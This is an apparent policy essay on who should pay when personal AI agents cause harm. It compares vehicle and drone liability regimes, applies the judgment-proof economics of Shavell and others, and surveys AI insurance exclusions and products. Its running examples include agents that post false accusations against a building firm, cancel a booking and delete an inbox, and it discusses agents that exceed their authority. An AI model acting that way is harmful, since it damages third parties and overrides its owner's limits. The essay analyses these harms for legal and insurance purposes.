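| German autonomous cars | The keeper, through the number plate | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Manufacturer, technical supervisor and KBA | The keeper must store data and share it with the victim |
| British self-driving cars | The insurer, and a company on a public register | The insurer, without proof of fault | That company, the licensed operator and the regulator | The company must be truthful with the government; inspectors investigate accidents |
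| Privately owned driverless cars in the US | The owner, through the number plate | Depends on the state, usually after proof of carelessness or a defect | Mainly the manufacturer | Mostly what a lawsuit brings out |
| US drones | The registered owner, usually with official help | Whoever was careless, with or without insurance | The pilot | What investigators find out |
| European and British drones | The registered operator | In Germany the keeper, who must be insured; in Britain the owner, who may not be | The operator before the flight, the pilot during it | Operator and pilot can each answer for their own duties |
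| US AI AGENT bill | The provider | Nobody new | The provider, under the FTC | The user can see the agent's records, but the victim has no such right |
| China's agent codes | The agent, and perhaps the company behind it | Nobody new | The registration company, by suspending the code | No known duty to the victim |

The law usually names whoever is easiest to find, even though that person may have done nothing wrong. In Germany this is tolerable because the car keeper's insurer pays and nobody has to show that the keeper did anything wrong. American drone owners and their victims have no such protection, and a victim who identifies the owner must still prove carelessness.

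Private owners mostly keep the duties that ordinary people can perform, such as buying insurance, installing an update or checking that a child has passed the drone test. A technical supervisor, licensed operator, pilot or manufacturer handles the difficult ones. Texas is an exception because it leaves private owners to supervise their own driverless cars. The AI AGENT draft is another because it would give someone who runs her own agent the same duties as OpenAI.

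Nearly all these regimes also rely on somebody who can stop the machine. The provider can stop a hosted agent, but the owner may be the only one who can stop a self-hosted agent. Stopping an agent also often achieves less than stopping a car, because a car that has pulled over is usually harmless, while warnings an agent has already sent to a builder's customers stay in their inboxes. Andrew Bird's agent could not restore the gym place it had cancelled. Checks before an agent acts therefore matter more than being able to stop it.

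### Who can prevent harm most cheaply?

Economists who study accident law ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and they call that person the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed putting strict liability on whichever party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A court using this test only has to choose who should decide which precautions are reasonable, instead of deciding that itself.

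The woman whose agent accused the wrong building firm is badly placed to decide how to prevent such mistakes, because she does not know how often agents confuse company names or what would stop them from doing so. She may also have too little money for liability to influence her much. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident costing $100,000 like one costing $30,000, since either would take everything they have.

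Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) expresses this as a formula. With the letters changed, a strictly liable owner chooses the level of care that minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, w)

where x is the cost of the care, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care, L is the size of the harm and w is the owner's wealth. The term min(L, w) is whichever of the two is smaller. Other people suffer the whole harm, so the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L.

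Suppose the harm would be $200,000, the woman has $20,000, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. (These figures are invented, and the real risk of such a large loss is probably much lower.) The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $200 a year to $100, so it is worth up to $100 a year to society. But it would reduce the woman's expected payment only from $20 to $10, so she would spend no more than $10 a year on it.

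Her limited wealth also affects whether she uses the agent. Without the precaution, the agent causes $200 of expected harm a year and costs her $20 in expected damages. If it is worth $100 a year to her, she will use it, although other people lose more than she gains.

Shavell showed that negligence can give a poor owner a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a careful owner then owes nothing. If a court counted the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would save the woman the full $20. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* found that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money and not just effort. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that, among people who dislike risk, some who could lose everything will spend more on care than some richer people. A woman who dislikes risk might therefore pay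 well over $10 to protect her savings.

She is still not the right person to find software errors. Suppose reading the agent's logs properly would take $1,000 worth of her time each year. It would prevent only $100 of expected harm, so it would not be worthwhile even for an owner who could pay the full $200,000. If the provider could achieve the same reduction for $2 per agent by making every agent check a company's name before posting about it, the check would be worth adding. For a million agents, it would cost $2 million and prevent about 500 harms a year, totaling $100 million.

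An owner's lack of money and lack of expertise therefore call for different remedies. Insurance can supply the money, but she still wouldn't understand the agent's logs well enough for reading them to be worthwhile. Some precautions are still easiest for her to take. She knows whether the agent needs access to her reviews account, and using a setting that holds public posts until morning would take her almost no effort.

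### Four rules for a $200,000 harm

Suppose the false posts cost the building firm $200,000 in contracts, and the law lets it recover lost income. The table shows roughly what it could collect under four possible rules, ignoring legal costs.

| Rule | Hosted agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is strictly liable | $20,000, once the provider names her | $20,000 if the firm finds her, otherwise nothing |
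| The provider is liable | $200,000 | Probably nothing, unless a company sold her the software |
| An insurer pays first | $200,000 | $200,000 if the firm finds her and she is insured |
| Agents are registered, with no new liability | Up to $20,000 from her if the firm proves its case | The same if she registered, otherwise perhaps nothing |

If the owner is strictly liable, the firm still loses $180,000 and the provider has little direct reason to spend the $2. The woman would not demand the fix as a customer either, because the false posts hurt somebody else. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that AI companies' customers generally have too little reason to pay for the safety of third parties.

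Making the provider liable solves this problem for hosted agents. The provider would make the fix, because $2 is less than $100. It would then have to recover about $102 a year from each customer, or $8.50 a month, which is a lot for an agent that is free or costs $20 a month. If the figures were right, though, the higher price would only reflect harm that strangers now bear.

Providers can be judgment-proof too. A start-up with a million users and $5 million in the bank could pay for 25 of these harms. Even with the fix, it would run out of money in less than three weeks. The rule would therefore need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital. For self-hosted agents, the only people it could hold liable might be volunteers who gave the software away. Legislators could make the company that supplies the model liable instead, but that company does not control the software around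 the model, and an owner who runs a downloaded model at home has no such supplier.

An insurer that pays first, as in Britain, would give the firm the full $200,000 without a dispute over the software. Shavell found that compulsory insurance also improves care if insurers can observe how careful people are and adjust their prices. In the example, a fair premium would be $200 a year without the precaution and $100 with it, so the woman would save $100 a year on her premium by taking it. If the insurer could not tell whether she had taken it and covered the whole loss, she would have no financial reason to take any care.

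Insurers should find hosted agents easier to judge than OpenClaw agents, because the most important precaution is in the product. An insurer can charge more to cover a product that lacks it. Customers would then pay up to $100 a year more for an agent with the $2 fix, so the provider would have a reason to make the fix even though the owner was liable. An OpenClaw owner chooses the model, the permissions and the add-ons, and can change them all the day after the insurer checks them.

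Registration without new liability or insurance achieves the least. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot be found from those who cannot pay, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. If the firm had only a one-in-four chance of tracing a strictly liable owner, the precaution would be worth $2.50 to her. A perfect register would raise that to $10, but not to $100. If owners had insurance but there were no register, the firm would not know which insurer to ask.

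### Where the comparison with vehicles is weakest

An insurer can charge for each car because a car can be in only one place, but charging for each agent is harder because an owner can run one today and fifty copies tomorrow. European drone rules suggest a partial answer, because they mostly register the operator rather than each drone. An insurer could similarly cover the owner and base the premium on how much her agents do.

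Simultaneous failures of many copies are harder to insure against. If a bad update caused 1,000 of a million agents to do $200,000 of damage each in the same week, insurers would owe $200 million. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* generally supports such insurance, but lists shocks that hit many policies at once among the gaps it would leave. Driverless cars have the same problem because many run the same software, but an agent can do its damage before anyone has noticed the update.

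Agents also cross borders more easily than cars. A woman in Lyon could use an American company's agent to accuse a firm in Leeds, and a French law requiring her to have insurance would not bind someone doing the same from a country with no such law. Oil tankers are a better precedent than cars. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, nearly all major oil terminals refuse tankers that lack liability insurance, wherever they come from. Banks and large websites could require agents to show proof of insurance. This would be harder to enforce than the tanker rule, because a website may be unable to tell that a visitor is an agent.

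The most serious difference may be the kind of harm. Car and drone rules can impose strict liability because a broken leg or windscreen is plainly a harm, but causing someone a financial loss is often legitimate. If the woman's agent books the last table at a restaurant, the next customer loses out, and nobody should have to pay for that. A strict liability rule for agents would need to specify which acts count as wrongs, such as making false accusations, gaining unauthorised access and cancelling other people's bookings. Courts would then have to decide whether an accusation was false or access was unauthorised, so claims would take longer than those for a broken windscreen.

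Some financial harm falls on owners themselves. Banks including NatWest and Bank of America have warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches (Howcroft, 2026, *Banks Warn AI Shopping Bots Raise Scam, Fraud and Data-Privacy Risks*). EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* reports that major merchants have rewritten their terms to treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's own. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, asks whether Visa, which is building purchasing agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases the customer does not want. A rule modelled on third-party car insurance would not settle this, because the person who loses money is the agent's own user.

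Courts may still hold companies responsible for reputational harm. Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. But Google published those summaries itself, while the woman's agent posted through her account.

Agents have no number plates. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that an agent generate its own identity when it starts and trade without a human sponsor. An agent that misbehaved would lose its reputation, which would warn its next trading partner but would not compensate the building firm. An ID helps victims only if someone who can pay is responsible for the agent, so banks and websites would have to refuse self-issued IDs.

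Insurers lack accident statistics too, so they cannot estimate p or L in Shavell's formula. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, identifies thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour as the main obstacles to pricing. In one of Li's examples, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, and it was hard to reconstruct afterwards what the agent had done and why. Lawsuit counts are a poor substitute for accident statistics. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related suits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but most AI litigation has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

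Insurers can partly make up for missing statistics by testing the product. AIUC, an insurance start-up, has auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and bases its prices on the results (Fortune (2025)). Yao suggests also using interaction logs and charging lower premiums for agents that ask before risky steps. Such tests can show that one agent is safer than another, but the premium depends on the yearly chance of serious harm, and the tests can't show whether that is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

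### Classifying agents by autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes shifting liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. It acknowledges that the comparison with British vehicle law is imperfect. Its five levels of autonomy depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside systems it can reach.

The woman's agent had a broad goal and web access, and she had told it not to ask questions, so it was probably at or near level 5. If she had kept a setting that required approval for every post, it might have been at level 3 or 4. The level can therefore depend on the owner's settings as well as the product, and a court would need to know what the settings were that night. A British court faces much the same problem when it has to decide whether a car was driving itself.

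Interface suggests that strict liability might suit level 5, where some danger remains even if everyone takes care. Whether it suits level 4 would depend on built-in checks, such as limits on which websites the agent can use. The brief is less clear about where responsibility should shift. In its summary, the shift begins at level 3, but in a later passage, users are expected to remain liable through level 3.

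The scheme would encourage developers to give users more control, which is partly its purpose. But having control doesn't make users competent to exercise it. A British user-in-charge has to take over a task the state has already tested them on, whereas the woman would probably have approved the warning about the wrong firm. If approval moved liability to her, providers could protect themselves by adding approval requests that their customers didn't understand. Interface partly anticipates this by telling developers and application providers to consider how a "reasonable average person" would interact with the system. A court that applied that test could ignore an approval if the request gave the user no useful information.

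Users might also become careless if they were never liable for highly autonomous agents. Interface therefore wants them to remain responsible for choosing an agent sensibly. Choosing an agent is harder than choosing a self-driving car, because British regulators must authorise the car before it can be used as self-driving, and nobody authorises agents. Interface asks in its brief whether level 5 agents should need authorisation in some high-risk settings. The British rules on altered software and missed updates suggest another way to keep owners careful. An insurer could pay the victim and then recover the money from an owner who had disabled a safety check or ignored a clear warning.

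As Interface acknowledges, there is little evidence that the British model works, because no cars have yet operated under the 2024 Act.

### What insurance covers now

The woman's home insurance might pay if her agent flooded the flat below by switching off her boiler, but probably not for what the agent wrote about the building firm. One standard American household form covers claims for bodily injury or property damage caused by an "occurrence" (PropertyCasualty360 (2021)). Fortune's *Personal liability insurance explained* lists libel, slander, intentional harm and business-related claims among the common exclusions. It reports that many insurance professionals recommend at least $300,000 to $500,000 of liability cover, which would be enough for a $200,000 flood.

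She may be able to buy protection against defamation claims separately. Loti's *Atypical Claims* mentions personal injury endorsements, which are additions to a household policy, and umbrella policies, which provide extra liability cover. She would have to check that the policy did not exclude statements made by software. Neither type of cover would necessarily help if her agent broke into a booking system without causing physical damage.

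Insurers have begun to exclude AI from business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that usually includes defamation.
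- Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- The last removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a business's products or completed work.

Another insurer, Berkley, has a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reported in November that such exclusions were spreading and that most businesses had not checked their policies.

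Joe Lam, who helped write the standard AI exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected some version to reach most types of insurance quickly, but added that some insurers might prefer to cover AI for a higher price. The exclusions reported so far are for businesses, though household policies could follow.

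Self-employed people could find that neither their household insurance nor their business insurance covers harm their agent causes. If a plumber's agent chases unpaid invoices and falsely accuses a customer of fraud, the plumber's household insurer may refuse the claim because it concerns his business, and his business insurer may refuse it because AI wrote the accusation.

Several insurers now sell businesses specialist cover for AI. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, offers smaller businesses a policy for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by their use of AI (IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*). ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents, bought a policy covering the agents' errors and unauthorised actions, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance coverage for emerging AI and social media liabilities*.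 AIUC's policies can cover both the company that sells an agent and its customers.

Cowbell's policy, available to American businesses from January 1, 2027, is especially relevant to agents because it applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). It may cover the cost of withdrawing false output and notifying the people who received it, which is much of what the building firm wants. The published list of third-party claims does not include defamation, but it may be incomplete.

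No equivalent policy seems to exist for a private person with a personal agent. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* explains that insurers have little claims history to work from. A private customer's premium would also pay for much less investigation than a company's.

### Who proposes compulsory cover

Several proposals would require insurance, but mostly for companies or high-risk systems. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance*, report that the European Parliament favoured compulsory cover for operators of certain high-risk AI systems and wanted the Commission to work with insurers to make it affordable. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance for developers or deployers could guarantee victims a minimum amount of compensation, as car insurance does. Interface proposes insurance that pays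 victims promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The proposal does not specify whether a private user would have to buy the policy.

Supporters expect insurers to prevent harm as well as pay for it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that car insurers fund research into safer headlights and use devices that monitor how customers drive. An insurer could similarly monitor an agent's permissions and unusual activity. But records of what a person's agent reads and writes reveal far more than records of braking, so many owners would reasonably object. For hosted agents, the insurer could test the product and leave each customer's records with the provider.

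The provider could also buy one policy for all its customers and include the cost in the subscription. Non-experts would then be insured without comparing exclusions, and the insurer would deal with a company that can fix the software. Providers of free agents would have to cover the premium some other way, such as through advertising, or start charging.

Self-hosted agents are the hardest to bring under such a requirement. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance can exclude people who can't afford the premium, even when their gain from the activity would exceed the expected harm. If no insurer would cover a home installation at any price, the requirement would amount to a ban. Cautious owners would obey it, but an owner nobody can identify, like MJ Rathbun's, could ignore it. To compensate the victims of such owners, legislators would need a fund like the one Britain's motor insurers pay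 for. The fund would have to decide whether an untraceable agent had caused the loss, which is harder to check than a collision.
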